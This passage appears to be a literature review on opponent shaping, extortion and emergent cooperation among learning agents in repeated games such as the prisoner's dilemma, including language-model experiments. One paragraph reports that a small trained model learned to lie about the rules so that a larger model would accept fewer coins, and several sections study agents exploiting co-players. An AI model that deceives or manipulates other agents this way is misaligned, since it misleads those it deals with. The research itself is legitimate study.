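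A closer parallel comes from economics. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, a rational player defects in that round because the other player has no later chance to retaliate. Both players can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* that this reasoning can fail when players are uncertain about each other. If the co-player might reward cooperation, cooperating for much of the game can be rational.

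Both ablations remove that kind of uncertainty. The agents don't reason backwards from the last round as the players in the theory do, and Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds long enough for their small networks to behave much as they would in an endless game. Still, labelled agents defect against each other, as the classical theory predicts for rational players who know each other to be rational.

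Learning agents don't always need a varied pool to cooperate. Bertrand and colleagues proved that simple Q-learners can shift from defection to Pavlov, and a deep Q-learning agent they trained against itself made the same shift after about 6,000 iterations. But Pavlov isn't stable with the payoffs that Weis and colleagues used.

Lee and colleagues also obtained full cooperation from agents trained only in self-play, using DUOS, a method that learns an update rule instead of a fixed network that plays the game. But in self-play, DUOS rewards each agent with the average of both agents' payoffs, which gives each a direct reason to help the other. Weis and colleagues trained their agents without a shared reward.

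### What the designer still chose

The training is plain in that the update rule contains no explicit shaping term, the agents share no reward, and no one assigns them the roles of shaper and learner. The researchers still made several choices that could affect the outcome, and the two ablations show that at least two of them, the varied pool and hidden identities, were essential.

They report results for only one mix, with half of the games against fixed policies. Agents might have too little reason to learn to infer if very few games were against fixed policies, and too little experience of one another to move from exploitation to cooperation if very many were. In the earlier calculation for memory-one agents, whether extortion was advantageous depended on the share of naive learners, and the mix could matter here for similar reasons.

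The fixed policies also come from one narrow family, in which each move depends only on the last round. They are drawn uniformly from all possible combinations of five probabilities, so an agent meets many kinds of response, but all of them are simple and none changes during the game. Weis and colleagues describe the pool as diverse but don't vary its diversity to test how much is needed or which policies lead to cooperation. A pool of unconditional cooperators and defectors, for example, would also require agents to identify their co-players, but would never reward them for cooperating.

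Hiding co-players' identities is easy in a simulation, but elsewhere an agent may know from the start whether it is dealing with a copy of itself, a simple program or an agent it has met before. The ablation suggests that this knowledge could remove the pressure towards cooperation, but it covers only an extreme case, in which the agent gets a complete and accurate description of every fixed policy during training.

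Inferring how a co-player behaves is more useful in a longer game. Every game in the experiments lasted 100 rounds, so an agent that spent a few rounds testing its co-player had more than 90 left in which to use the result. In a five-round game, the same test would take up most of the game, and agents might do better to play one compromise strategy against everyone. A long game also gives an agent more time to benefit from influencing a co-player that adapts.

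For each experiment, the researchers tuned the A2C agents by searching over the learning rate, the scaling of rewards and three other settings, and they report the best-performing combination. They don't report how many of the other combinations ended in defection. If they judged performance by the agents' rewards, the search would have favoured settings that led to cooperation.

The paper's list of settings covers the main experiment and the tests of the mechanism but not the ablations. If the ablated agents used the settings chosen for the mixed pool, they had less chance of succeeding than the agents in the main experiment. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, given how often ordinary learners end up defecting in the IPD, but tuning the ablated agents separately would make the comparison stronger.

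The A2C objective also includes a small bonus for keeping the choice of moves random, a common way to stop an agent from settling on one behaviour too early. This bonus had ten times as much weight in the main experiment as in the separate tests of the mechanism. It keeps agents trying moves they would otherwise abandon, which may help them leave mutual defection, though it doesn't favour cooperation as such.

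Other groups have yet to test how much these choices matter. Lee and colleagues cite the experiment in their November 2026 paper but didn't include its agents in their tournament or in the reproduction tests they ran beforehand.

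## By what steps does adapting within a game lead to shaping and then to cooperation?

Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation by arguing that one network plays two roles. During a game, it adapts in context towards whatever earns the most reward against that co-player, as a naive learner does. Between games, gradient updates change its weights to reinforce behaviour that earns more reward with co-players who adapt in this way. Over many games, the same network can therefore become a learning-aware agent.

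The earlier mixed pool needed separate agents for the two roles:

| | Pool with naive learners | Pool with fixed policies |
|---|---|---|
| What adapts quickly | A naive learner's weights, after each batch of games | Each learning agent's replies, from round to round |
| What adapts slowly | A learning-aware agent's weights, after 20 games | The same learning agents' weights, after a batch of complete games |

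The extortion argument also applies to quick adaptation within a game, even if that adaptation doesn't resemble gradient learning. An extorter gains from any co-player that ends up playing its best response, whether the co-player reaches that response by small steps over many games or works it out within one.

Weis and colleagues tested the three steps of this account in sequence, training the agents separately for each. They ran all three steps with ten random seeds for PPI (their method with a built-in simulator) and five for A2C (the standard policy-gradient method).

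### Step 1: finding the best response within a game

The researchers first trained an agent only against random memory-one policies, then tested it against specific fixed strategies. With both training methods, the agent quickly moved to the best response to each strategy within a single game.

A memory-one co-player bases its move on the last round, which has four possible outcomes. In a long game, the agent therefore needs to choose only one move for each outcome, which leaves only 2⁴, or 16, candidate replies. The agent has to estimate four probabilities from the co-player's moves, one for each outcome, and pick the reply that suits them. Because its co-players react but never learn, this step shows only that the agent can identify a co-player and reply well.

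It is unclear how general this ability is. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on linear functions in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* With little variety in training, in-context learning worked only on the kinds of function in the training data, but with more variety it extended to the whole space of linear functions. The pool in step 1 covers every memory-one policy but no other policies.

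The classic extortion strategies are also memory-one policies, so the agent from step 1 may treat an extorter as just another fixed policy that rewards cooperation enough to make it worthwhile.

### Step 2: exploiting an agent that adapts

Weis and colleagues then froze the weights of the agent from step 1 and trained a new agent against it alone. The frozen agent still adapts during each game but starts afresh in the next. The new agent learned to get it to cooperate on unequal terms. It earned about 0.9 per round with PPI and about 1.25 with A2C, whereas constant defection would earn almost nothing once the frozen agent had adapted.

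Mutual cooperation gives each player 1, so the PPI agent scored less than it would have by cooperating fully and fairly. The unequal split, rather than the score, is the evidence that it extorts its co-player. A tit-for-tat player would score close to 1 against a frozen agent that replied perfectly, so either the frozen agent replied imperfectly or the PPI extorter had not found the best strategy. The A2C score, by contrast, is impossible under fair play, because with these payoffs, when one player averages 1.25, its co-player can average at most 0.5.

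For comparison, an exact extorter with a factor of 3 would earn 0.9 if its co-player cooperated in 70% of rounds and 1.25 if its co-player cooperated in 97%. Meulemans and colleagues fitted the extortion formula to their agents. Weis and colleagues do not report doing this, so it isn't known how closely either of their agents follows the formula.

Weis and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between the scores. The frozen PPI agent may be harder to exploit, or A2C may have found a better way to exploit its target. Each new agent faced only a frozen agent trained by its own method. Swapping the targets would show which explanation is right, but they don't report doing so.

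They also noticed that the A2C agent's exploitation was irregular during the game, while the PPI agent's looked more like ordinary extortion. They suspect the A2C agent had learned a complex adversarial strategy, one that exploits this particular network's weaknesses. Such a strategy might fail against any other co-player.

An adapting agent can be vulnerable to more than extortion. For example, suppose it assumes that its co-player follows a fixed rule that depends only on the agent's last move, and at first considers all such rules equally likely. The co-player has cooperated all 30 times after the agent cooperated and defected all 8 times after it defected. The agent therefore estimates the chance that the co-player will cooperate as 31/32 after it cooperates and 1/10 after it defects. It will keep cooperating as long as the first estimate exceeds the second by more than ½.

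If the co-player now starts defecting every time, the first estimate falls to 31/52 after 20 betrayals, which is when the gap first drops below ½. The co-player earns 2 from each betrayal and averages about 1.2 per round over the 58 rounds.

The agent reasons correctly but falsely assumes that its co-player's rule doesn't change. Step 1 encourages this assumption because every co-player in it is fixed. The A2C agent may have found a strategy like this, but nobody has analysed its strategy in enough detail to say.

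### Step 3: training two extorters against each other

Next, Weis and colleagues trained two agents that had learned to extort against each other. With PPI, cooperation rose both within a game and from one stage of training to the next. The researchers interpret this as each agent steering the other's in-context adaptation towards cooperation, with the weight updates then reinforcing the change.

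The rise in cooperation within a game is the more informative result, because two copies of an exact extorter with a factor of 3 cooperate less and less as they play. But the rise might not require in-context learning. If two identical players react only to each other's last move, their rate of cooperation approaches a steady level. Their distance from that level is multiplied each round by the gap between their probability of cooperating after the other player cooperates and after the other player defects. With a gap of 0.71, only about 3% of the distance remains after ten rounds.

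A short rise at the start could therefore come from simple players who open with defection, but a rise lasting dozens of rounds would need a longer memory. Weis and colleagues don't report checking whether memory-one policies fitted to the agents' moves would produce the same curve.

The rise across games fits the two-timescale account but doesn't establish it, because two extorters with no in-context adaptation also learned to cooperate in the exact-gradient calculation above.

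It is also unclear how well the agents entering this step could adapt in context. The A2C extorters had started from random weights and trained against one frozen network, so they had not needed to learn to tell different co-players apart. PPI agents normally get some practice at this in pretraining. Testing the extorters against the fixed strategies from step 1 would show whether they, too, find best responses within a game.

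The A2C agents behaved less consistently in this step. They moved towards cooperation at first, but with some seeds they later fell back into mutual defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, even though they had already used a learning rate of 0.0005, a tenth of the rate in the first two steps. They don't say how many of the five runs fell back.

The training set-up may be part of the cause. From step 3 on, each agent trains against a single other learning agent, with no fixed policies in the pool. The earlier ablation that led to defection used the same arrangement and differed only in the starting policies. Without varied co-players, the agents may gradually lose the habits that made cooperation worthwhile. Agents trained with PPI might keep those habits longer because PPI retrains on games from all earlier phases.

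If this is right, the collapse supports the idea that the pool has to stay mixed. But it also means that briefly learning to extort is not enough to secure cooperation under ordinary sampled training, even though Meulemans and colleagues found that it was enough with exact gradients.

### What the mixed pool looks like partway through

In the main experiment, all three steps would have to happen together in agents that start with no extortion strategy. The games that Weis and colleagues recorded partway through training give some idea of the steps' order. When two learning agents met, each tried to extort the other at the start of the game, and cooperation then increased.

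The explanation predicts this order of events, and here nobody had arranged it. But the agents don't know in the opening rounds whom they are facing. Half of their co-players are random policies, and defecting against most of those earns more than cooperating. An agent could therefore defect at first, then cooperate once it found that its co-player rewarded cooperation. This would produce much the same pattern without the agent shaping its co-player's behavior.

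The agent's early moves may shape the co-player, or they may only reflect uncertainty about it. One way to test this would be to replace those moves with cooperative or random ones. If the original moves shape the co-player, replacing them should make it cooperate on terms less favourable to the agent later in the game. If they only reflect uncertainty, replacing them should do the agent little harm. The published snapshots show how the agents behaved but don't include this test.

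### Influencing a learner or recognising a type

An agent infers a type if it works out which rule its co-player follows and chooses a good reply. It models a learner if it takes into account that the co-player's behaviour will change with experience. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) describes how an agent can influence a learner through actions that change the learner's accumulated experience and therefore its later responses. For an agent that learns in context, this experience is the history of the game.

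By this standard, step 2 provides the clearest evidence of influence. The frozen agent comes to cooperate because of what the other agent does, and the other agent earns more as a result.

This result is much weaker evidence that the exploiter models learning. The frozen agent changes its replies during a game, but it does so in the same way in every game, so the exploiter is in effect facing a single type of opponent with a long memory. Ordinary reinforcement learning can find the moves that lead the frozen agent to cooperate, even if the exploiter can't recognise learning in any other co-player.

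PPI agents have a predictive model that might capture how a co-player learns, but accurate predictions in familiar games wouldn't guarantee that it does so accurately. In a case Weis and colleagues analysed, a PPI agent correctly predicts everything that happens in its games, but its predictions about moves nobody makes can still be wrong. One could give a trained agent an invented history and compare its prediction with the co-player's real response, but the researchers don't report doing this.

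### Tests that could tell them apart

One possible test of whether an agent is exploiting the way its co-player learns uses only the agents' scores. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024) describes a benchmark for this, the Stackelberg value, which is the most a player can earn by committing to a strategy and letting the co-player choose its best response. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that in some games a player can keep earning more than this against learners that favour whichever action has the best average record so far, which requires exploiting the way they learn. No-swap-regret learners, which have a stricter guarantee, cannot be exploited in this way.

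Those proofs concern choices among a fixed set of actions, so applying the benchmark to the IPD means treating a policy for the whole game as one action. The benchmark is then just under 1.5, the limit M-FOS nearly reached against a naive learner.

Shaper's score of 1.9 against a naive learner in the earlier experiments passes this test. The scores of 0.9 and 1.25 in step 2 fail it, but failing doesn't settle the question, because the betrayal strategy in the calculation above directly exploits learning and still averages only 1.2.

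A second kind of test stops one player from changing. Lee and colleagues ran this test on DUOS, their learned update rule. By the last of 50 games, a naive learner was cooperating with DUOS in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in only 16.4%. When the researchers replayed the series with DUOS's final policy fixed from the first game, the learner ended up cooperating in 14.1% of rounds. The learner's cooperation therefore depended on how DUOS's policy had changed over the series.

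This is good evidence of influence, but it doesn't show that DUOS was responding to the learner's progress. A sequence of policies fixed in advance might have worked as well. A control could replay a sequence that DUOS had produced against a different learner. If the replayed sequence worked less well, DUOS must have been adjusting to the learner it was facing.

In the test described earlier, Shaper switched to constant defection after Khan and colleagues stopped its co-player from learning. Shaper had never trained against a co-player that stopped learning. But defection was the best response to the frozen policies it faced, so Shaper could have succeeded by defecting for as long as this kept earning high rewards, without detecting that the learning had stopped.

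The same idea would work for agents that adapt in context. Researchers could let the frozen agent from step 2 adapt for 30 rounds and then hold its way of responding fixed. If the agent was by then cooperating unconditionally, an exploiter that tracked its adaptation should soon stop rewarding it and defect for the rest of the game, while an exploiter with a memorised routine would carry on as before. Weis and colleagues do not report such a test.

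They also do not report examining what their networks represent internally, although methods for doing so exist. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) uses linear probes, which are simple models trained to read a particular quantity from a network's internal activity. For repeated games, the researchers collected 4,000 plays and trained probes to recover the co-player's strategy from a language model's internal activity.

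A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* describes a more direct test, in which researchers recorded a transformer's internal summary of the process behind one sequence and inserted it while the transformer was reading another. The transformer then made its predictions by applying the first sequence's process to the second sequence's current state. A game between two memory-one players is a random process of much the same kind, so a similar intervention could show whether an agent's choice to cooperate depends on an internal estimate of its co-player's type.

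Finding out whether an agent models how its co-player learns would take a more demanding comparison. Two co-players could behave alike at round 50 even though one adapted quickly and the other slowly. An agent that tracks only current behaviour would represent them the same way, while one that models learning should also represent the difference in speed and change how long it rewards each co-player before trying to exploit it.

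Testing against unfamiliar learning rules would provide another check, because an agent that had memorised how to handle one learner should do worse when the rule changes. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, the naive learner took larger steps than any DUOS had met in training. This changed how fast the learner adapted but not the kind of learning rule it used, and the tournament did not include Weis and colleagues' in-context agents.

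## How do these agents fare against co-players and games they were not trained on?

An agent that has learned to steer one kind of learner may not be able to steer any other. Researchers can test this by pairing agents trained with different methods, or by moving an agent to a new game. Lee and colleagues did both in November 2026. They held tournaments in five games between their method, DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping), and rebuilt versions of earlier methods.

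### A learned rule for changing one's policy

A DUOS agent plays a memory-one policy and revises it after each 20-round match. A recurrent network computes the revision. For each of the five situations in the IPD, the network takes in how often the situation arose, how often the co-player then cooperated, the agent's probability of cooperating and the agent's average reward. It also receives the agent's payoffs, but not the co-player's policy, payoffs or learning rule. It outputs a change to each of the five cooperation probabilities.

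The network's weights stay fixed during play. In training, Lee and colleagues adjust the weights to maximise the agent's return over a series of 100 matches. They add random noise to the network's outputs and reinforce the changes that lead to higher returns in later matches. The objective has no explicit shaping term, so the agent learns to shape only if shaping increases its return.

Training starts with a mixed pool in which 40% of the series are self-play, 40% are against naive learners, 10% are against unconditional cooperators, and 10% are against unconditional defectors. Six further rounds add tit-for-tat, other fixed strategies, and exploiters, which are networks trained to earn as much as they can against the current version of DUOS. These six rounds account for 1,200 of the 2,000 training steps.

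In self-play, each agent receives the average of both agents' returns, so this part of the training partly builds in cooperation between copies.

### Exploiting learners and cooperating with copies

In the IPD tournament, players got 3 each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got 0.

Over 50 matches, DUOS averaged 3.96 per round against a naive learner. The learner averaged 0.90, less than the 1 it could have secured by always defecting. By the last match, the learner was cooperating in nearly every round while DUOS mostly defected.

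The freezing test described earlier shows that DUOS's final policy benefits from cooperation it couldn't have produced by itself. When DUOS used that policy from the first match, the learner mostly defected, and DUOS's reward in the last match fell from 4.39 to 1.37. Unlike the Good Shepherd, then, DUOS has not found a fixed strategy to which any learner would give in.

The figure of 4.39 is also slightly above the Stackelberg value of about 4.33 for these payoffs. DUOS exceeded that value only late in the series, and its average over all 50 matches was lower.

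Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over the series and 99.8% by the end. Pairs of agents trained from different random seeds showed a similar pattern, so cooperation doesn't depend on the two agents being identical.

### How the earlier methods did in the IPD

Each entrant's score was its average reward per round against all the others, leaving out matches against its own copies. DUOS came first with 2.18, followed by LOLA with a fitted model of its co-player (1.96), Shaper (1.94) and M-FOS (1.91).

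DUOS earned less than its co-player in six of its eight pairings, but the score is based on reward, not wins. Its largest gains came against the naive learner, though it would still lead LOLA by 1.93 to 1.83 without those matches.

The results for three earlier shaping methods show how much depends on the training partners. All three had trained only against naive learners:

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
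|---|---|---|
| M-FOS with naive learner | 3.88 | 1.08 |
| Shaper with naive learner | 3.53 | 1.57 |
| COALA-PG with naive learner | 2.02 | 1.93 |
| M-FOS with Shaper | 1.42 | 1.35 |
| M-FOS with COALA-PG | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| Shaper with COALA-PG | 1.34 | 1.36 |

M-FOS and Shaper exploit the learner heavily, but when any two of the three methods play each other, they earn little more than the payoff for mutual defection. This fits Meulemans and colleagues' explanation, since none of the three had trained with other shapers.

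COALA-PG came last, with a score of 1.54. The rebuilt version that entered had not trained in a mixed pool, so its low score is not evidence against such training.

The score raises a doubt about transfer. This version had trained on series of 20 matches with 10 rounds each, but the tournament's series were five times as long and used a different naive learner. Although it had passed its test of shaping naive learners, it earned barely more than the one in the tournament. The cause could be the longer series, the unfamiliar learner or a flaw in the reconstruction.

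### Which results could be reproduced

Lee and colleagues set a pass mark for almost every reproduction test before running it. Two methods failed and did not enter the tournament. LOQA, which shapes co-players through estimates of how they value their actions, passed in one of three runs with the settings in its paper and in none of three with those in its released code. Advantage Alignment, a related method, failed in all six runs. Its developers had not released code for their IPD experiment, so Lee and colleagues had to rebuild it.

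Shaper scored 2.97 in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, slightly below the pass mark of 3.15, and was included with a warning. Reciprocator, which rewards an agent for returning the help or harm it receives, passed in all eight runs with its released code but in none with the formula in its paper. M-FOS did better in the Coin Game than its developers had reported.

These mixed results make it risky to rely on any single paper's account of a method. The tournament also has a weakness, because Lee and colleagues chose the entrants and format and entered their own method.

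### Other games

Four methods played all five games. In the table, 1 is the score of the best entrant in that game and 0 that of the worst:

| Method | IPD | Matching Pennies | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Coin Game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Shaper | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| M-FOS | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
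| Naive learner | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

In Chicken and Stag Hunt, DUOS used the update rule it had learned in the IPD, without further training. The other trained entrants had trained on each game.

In Chicken, two drivers who both swerve get 3 each. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4, and if neither does, they crash and both get 0. Shaper and M-FOS drove straight and earned about 3.9 per round against the naive learner, which learned to swerve. When they played each other, neither swerved, and they earned 0.26 and 0.06. The table makes the effect on their overall scores look larger than it was, because all the entrants finished between 1.34 and 1.56.

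DUOS didn't give way to Shaper or M-FOS either, and crashed into both most of the time. In a smaller tournament without Shaper, the researchers compared it with a version trained on Chicken. That version swerved for M-FOS, which raised its reward in those matches from 0.11 to 0.98 and its overall score from 1.81 to 2.11. The original still ranked first, partly because it kept its rivals' scores low. The version trained on Chicken ranked third because its swerving also raised M-FOS's overall score, from 1.60 to 2.31.

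In Stag Hunt, two players who both hunt stag get 4 each, a player who hunts hare gets 3, and a lone stag hunter gets 0. DUOS earned more than its co-player in every pairing but came fifth of seven, with 3.42 compared with 3.67 for M-FOS. A player can only earn more than its partner in this game by giving up the larger shared reward. In the tournament without Shaper, training on Stag Hunt raised DUOS's score by 0.25.

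DUOS's cooperation with its own copies carried over to Chicken, where it earned 2.92 out of a possible 3, and to Stag Hunt, where it earned 3.79 out of 4. The network receives the payoffs as an input, but they never varied during training, so it could not learn what different payoffs would mean. The transfer probably depends on how the rule reacts to rewards and to the co-player's moves.

In Matching Pennies, Shaper had the best average score, but DUOS won every pairing, though it beat Shaper only very narrowly. DUOS won them all because it had trained against exploiters. Before that stage, it lost to Shaper and to two versions of M-FOS, and a newly trained exploiter could gain 0.38 per round from it, compared with 0.14 afterwards. In the IPD, the same stage made no clear difference to DUOS's score or to how much an exploiter could gain.

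The Coin Game has too many situations for DUOS to adjust each one separately, so its network chooses a multiplier between −1 and 1 for the updates of REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. Training settled on multipliers between 0.99 and 1.00, so DUOS became an ordinary REINFORCE learner.

It still earned 0.23 per step against a naive PPO learner, which earned −0.22. Beating a naive learner therefore does not show that an agent is shaping it. Shaper's first place should also be read with caution, because Shaper and M-FOS start the game already able to collect coins, whereas DUOS starts each series with a random policy and has only 16 short games in which to learn.

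### Larger worlds and more players

In IPD in the Matrix, where players move around a grid and collect coins, shapers that had trained only on naive learners sometimes did well together. Khan and colleagues found that two M-FOS agents earned 16.25 each, about the same as two Shapers and roughly three times as much as two naive learners. When Shaper played the Good Shepherd, Shaper earned 28.61 and the Good Shepherd earned 20.23. But M-FOS and the Good Shepherd earned less than 2 each when they played each other. How well two shapers do together depends heavily on the pairing, though these results come from only five seeds.

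*Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi et al., 2023) extended Shaper to groups of three to five players in four games without a grid. With one Shaper agent among naive learners, total rewards were usually higher than with LOLA. The advantage of both methods over naive learning shrank as the groups grew.

A rough calculation suggests one reason. In their version of the IPD, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives every other player 2. Suppose a single shaper cooperates only if all the naive learners cooperated in the previous round. A learner's cooperation then earns it a reward only if the others cooperate too. If each learner cooperates with probability *q* and there are *K* of them, cooperating pays in a long game when

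2*q*^(*K*−1) > 1.

This always holds with one learner, but *q* must exceed 0.5 with two learners and 0.79 with four. Learners that begin by choosing at random would be well short of 0.79, so the shaper would need another way to get them started.

Adding more Shapers helped in some games and hurt in others. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), total reward was highest when about a third of the group were Shapers. When Shapers were the majority, they exploited the remaining learners so heavily that the total fell. More Shapers helped in Snowdrift, where one player clearing the road is enough for everyone.

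Stag Hunt and a shared-resource game generally reward cooperation only if most of the group cooperates. In groups of three, two Shapers achieved a cooperating majority, with one of them cooperating and the other defecting, but Shapers failed to do this in larger groups. All the Shapers in a group had trained together, so these experiments don't show how they would behave with shapers they hadn't trained with.

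Weis and colleagues tested their in-context agents more narrowly, using only the two-player IPD. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes Advantage Alignment as suitable for more than two agents and for complex environments, but that method keeps an explicit shaping term. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) provide five-player games with hidden rules in *OpenSocialJax*, but they tested prompted language models that had not trained together.

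### Adapting to unfamiliar partners

Research on fully cooperative games separately tests whether a network with memory can work out how an unfamiliar partner behaves, which is one part of the proposed mechanism. The partners share a reward, so no player gains by exploiting another.

In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train a recurrent network to play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup. Its training partners differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and served, and the agent could tell its partner which task to do. With partners whose combinations of speeds it had not seen in training, the agent did better than an agent without memory and one trained with a single partner. When the researchers swapped the partner halfway through a game for one with the opposite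 strengths, the agent reassigned the tasks and soup production recovered.

Linear probes could read the partner's speeds from the network's internal activity. They worked much less well when the agent had trained with the same range of partners but without the power to assign tasks. To form a detailed model of its partner, the agent therefore needed a way to use the information, in addition to memory and varied partners. But the agent influenced its partners by direct command, and the partners never learned.

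Training with more varied partners can also improve an agent's results in its worst pairings. In *PopGen* (2026), agents trained with larger and more diverse sets of partners, on the same training budget, earned more with the unfamiliar partner they did worst with.

*CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) trained a transformer, the Coordination Transformer, by imitation instead of reward. The training data came from 36 pairs, each with a partner that had its own hidden preferences and an agent trained to work well with it. The transformer learned to predict that agent's moves from up to five earlier games. With unfamiliar partners in five Overcooked kitchens, it averaged 68.8 points, compared with 56.2 for the best method that did not adjust its weights during testing.

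The transformer's scores rose over about the first 15 games with a new partner. When the researchers suddenly switched partners, it recovered within six games. It did worse with a memory of more than five games, apparently because old games no longer reflected how the pair was playing. The test partners were new to the transformer, but the researchers had produced them in the same way as the training partners.

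*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much poorer results from similar methods, including the one that Coordination Transformer builds on. The tests used a harder version of Overcooked, in which agents see only part of the kitchen and the recipe changes after each delivery. With unfamiliar partners, the two main methods averaged 8.1 and 7.4 points, while random play scored 7.4. In unfamiliar kitchens, random play beat both. Scores did not rise over repeated games, and larger networks and longer memories made little difference.

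The choice of test partners may explain part of this failure. Jing and colleagues tested the agents with hand-written partners. In most of the familiar kitchens, the most capable of these partners scored about 40 points with almost any co-player, and the least capable scored about zero, so adapting to them could make little difference to the score. But they also report failures with unfamiliar partners of the kind used in training, so the change of partner type cannot be the whole explanation.

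The simulated partners in all these cooperative experiments followed fixed policies, whereas people can adapt as they play. Wang and colleagues had 36 participants play eight rounds of Overcooked with each of four agents. Pairs with Coordination Transformer averaged 63.5 points, compared with 53.0 for the next best agent, and half the participants chose it as their favourite partner. Participants rated it only slightly more adaptable than the runner-up, at 3.1 to 2.9.

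## Does the same thing happen when language models are trained together?

Most of the agents described so far were small networks that started from random weights and learned a single game. A large language model, by contrast, has already trained on an enormous range of text, including many descriptions of people cooperating, cheating and retaliating, and it can adapt to what it reads in its prompt without changing its weights. Weis and colleagues cite these features in suggesting that their route to cooperation should extend to such models, though their own experiments used only small recurrent networks.

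Some researchers prompt an already trained language model to play these games and record its moves, which reveals habits the model acquired during its earlier training. Others train language models on the rewards from playing each other, and only this second approach can show whether multi-agent training makes them learning-aware.

### ShapeLLM: one language model shapes another

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Segura, Hailes and Musolesi adapted Shaper to language models. Shaper tracks its co-player's learning in a recurrent network's hidden state, which a transformer lacks. Their method, ShapeLLM, puts this information in the prompt instead. Before each move, the shaper reads the result of the last round and how many times each outcome has occurred so far in the series of games. Its co-player, a naive learner, sees only the rules and the last round.

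Both players were copies of Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model. The researchers trained them with PPO, adjusting only a small set of added weights. Each series had five games of 20 rounds, so the naive learner updated five times for each update of the shaper.

For comparison, the researchers also trained pairs of naive learners. These are the average rewards per round after training:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's co-player |
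|---|---|---|---|
| IPD | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| IPD with a changed reward for the shaper | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The scores imply that in this IPD, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. The Stackelberg value for these payoffs is about 3.67. The shaper scored more than that, so it was exploiting a learner that had failed to protect itself.

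During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while, which kept the learner cooperating, and finally cut most of the rest. By then the learner was cooperating in almost every round, and it probably defected too rarely to discover that defecting would increase its reward.

In Matching Pennies, the shaper won nearly every round, even though a player can break even by choosing at random. In Chicken, each pair of naive learners settled on one driver swerving and the other going straight, which is the better role. Either naive learner could end up with that role, but the shaper always got it when it played.

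Seeing more of the past was not enough to produce these results. In a test with two naive learners, one received a summary of the current game but still updated after every game, and it did not become an effective shaper.

Other shapers trained against learners that began by cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, and earned between 3.95 and 3.99 in the IPD. But each shaper was tested on the same learner it had trained with, so these scores don't show how it would play against a new one.

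The last two rows of the table show shaping that benefits both players. In Stag Hunt, nine out of ten pairs of naive learners ended up hunting hare, while every pair with a shaper learned to hunt stag. Hunting stag together pays both players the most, so their interests did not conflict. In the changed IPD, the researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation above all its other payoffs. This gave the shaper a direct incentive to bring about cooperation, which a self-interested player lacks in the ordinary game.

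ShapeLLM keeps the fixed split between a shaper and a naive learner that Weis and colleagues wanted to remove. It shows that a language model can learn to exploit another model's learning, which is the first of two steps in the proposed route to cooperation. Segura and colleagues don't report training two shapers against each other, so the second step remains untested.

### Ordinary training makes language models greedy

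Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models in self-play using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models on rewards. GRPO runs a group of games from the same starting conditions and compares each game's return with the average of the others. It makes the moves from better-than-average games more likely. In the multi-agent version, each player maximises only its own reward.

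The researchers used three games, each lasting ten rounds:

- **IPD:** The payoffs are those of Lee and colleagues' tournament. The prompt never mentions the prisoner's dilemma and calls the two moves A and B.
- **Split No-Comm:** Two players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both know all the values. They claim items at the same moment, and if their claims exceed the supply, they share the items in proportion to the claims.
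- **Trust-and-Split:** Two players divide ten coins. Each privately receives a rock, paper or scissors hand, and coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. The players exchange one message each before making their claims.

In both splitting games, the players earn most in total if everything goes to whoever values it more, but each player can gain in the current round by claiming everything.

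Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and all of them became greedy in all three games. In the IPD, every model's reward started above the mutual-defection level but fell during training. In Trust-and-Split, the agents reported their hands truthfully to each other but still claimed all the coins.

Ordinary multi-agent training therefore removed the cooperative habits these models had learned from human text and earlier training. This agrees with Weis and colleagues' finding that small networks learn to defect when they train only against another learning agent.

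Ordinary training can also teach a small model to exploit a larger one. Piche and colleagues froze GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, at its low reasoning setting and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against it in Trust-and-Split. The small model's reward rose as the larger one's fell. The small model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model believed it and asked for fewer coins. A single run against GPT-5 nano showed the same pattern.

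The set-up resembles the experiment in which Weis and colleagues trained a new agent against a frozen one that adapted in context. But a lie about the rules can work within a single round, so such a lie is not evidence that the small model had learned to steer how its co-player adapts over a game.

### Adding an explicit shaping term

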